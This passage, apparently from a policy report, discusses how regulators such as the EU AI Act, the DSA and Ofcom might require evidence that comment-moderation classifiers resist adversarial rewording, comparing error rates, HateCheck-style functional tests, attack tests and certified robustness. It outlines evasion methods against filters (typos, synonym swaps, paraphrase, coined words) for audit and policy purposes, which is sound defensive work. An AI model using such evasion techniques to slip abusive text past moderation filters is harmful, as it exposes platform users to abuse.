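Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) comes closest to addressing adversarial rewording. It requires systems to resist outsiders who try to change their output by exploiting weaknesses, and it specifically mentions inputs designed to make a model err. But the duty applies only to high-risk systems, which are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for uses the Act lists in areas such as education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice.

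Moderating comments on a public platform is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The same toxicity classifier could become high-risk if an employer used it to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, because the category depends more on the system's purpose than on the model. Even then, Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of robustness without prescribing a method.

Some moderation tools now run on large general-purpose models. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing for systemic risks. This duty doesn't require anyone to measure how often reworded insults get past a particular platform's filter.

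### What each kind of evidence establishes

Since the laws leave the method open, a platform has several ways to show that its classifier works. The most familiar is to report average error rates. Another is to run functional tests, which examine one ability at a time. HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech classifiers that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, has 3,728 short test cases covering 29 functions. Some functions test whether the classifier recognises a slur or a threat. Others test that it does not flag harmless text, such as a post that quotes abuse to condemn it. Five of the functions concern altered spelling, such as swapped letters and extra spaces.

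HateCheck includes tests for negated hate, so it can expose the negation fault that certificates miss. But its cases are fixed and public, so a developer can train on them. Passing also shows little about wordings outside the suite.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | How often the classifier errs on a sample of ordinary comments | How it handles wordings that evaders have not yet tried |
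| Functional tests | Whether it handles particular kinds of sentence correctly | Other sentences, especially if the developer trained on the suite |
| Attack tests | That certain evasions exist, with examples people can read | Whether a stronger attack would find more |
| Certificates | That no text in the perturbation set changes the verdict | Texts outside the set, and whether the verdict is right |

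An auditor would learn most by running an attack test and computing certificates on the same comments with the same synonym lists, since the true robustness lies between the two results. No useful certificate exists for whole-comment paraphrases, so the auditor would have to rely on attack tests and human readers for those.

### The case for requiring certificates

A valid certificate for listed synonym swaps will still hold if someone publishes a better search program, but the result of an attack test may not. In the typo experiments by Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, a regulator that relied on the simulated attack would have greatly overestimated one network's robustness.

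Auditors who have the model, the threshold, the synonym lists and the test comments can also check certificates by rerunning the calculation, without trusting the platform's choice of attack. At the speed Jia and colleagues reported for film reviews, computing interval bounds for 10,000 texts would take under a minute. The randomized smoothing method CERT-ED would need almost seven hours on one processor for the same number of texts of about 38 words, which is manageable for an audit.

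The same calculation can serve as a test at each model update, when the old certificates no longer apply anyway. Replaying old attacks tests only wordings that someone has already tried, whereas recalculating on the new model would cover every listed swap, including those that failed against the old model. Ofcom already expects evidence of regression testing, which checks that an update hasn't broken something that worked before, and certified accuracy could be one of the measures.

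### The case against making them a duty

A duty to certify would direct effort towards attacks that researchers can describe precisely, which may not be the most important ones. A platform could meet a legal target for synonym swaps while its users switched to newly coined words or to paraphrasing, which took fewer queries in Becker and colleagues' experiments.

The target would also depend on the synonym lists. If platforms wrote their own, they could raise their certified accuracy by shortening them. A regulator could impose a common list, but publishing it would show evaders which words it leaves out. Sharing it only with auditors would prevent that, but then the public couldn't judge whether the certified accuracy meant anything. Either way, someone would have to update the list in every language the platform moderates.

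Computing time is a weak objection to yearly audits, though a strong one to certifying every comment. Lost accuracy is the larger problem. If interval training lowered accuracy on comments as much as it did on film reviews, platforms would miss more abuse, wrongly remove more comments, or both.

People outside the field may wrongly take "certified" to mean that a filter is safe or fair. Ofcom's draft guards against a similar misunderstanding by stating that accreditation does not amount to approval or endorsement of a tool. A certificate would need to state just as plainly which rewordings it covers.

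The most serious objection is that a duty could lead platforms to choose models because they are easy to verify. Proofs that pass through every layer are easier to compute for small networks, and randomized smoothing needs more compute with large ones, so a small classifier would be the easiest way to comply. In *EvoHarmBench*, however, rewriting succeeded more often against small moderation models than against large ones. Those small models had no certified training, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that a legal target could raise certified accuracy while making real evasion easier.

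This objection is stronger against requiring a level of certified accuracy than against requiring disclosure. A regulator could require platforms to publish the results of attack tests and the false-flag rate, and could accept certificates as additional evidence. That would go well beyond Article 15 of the DSA without excluding the larger models.
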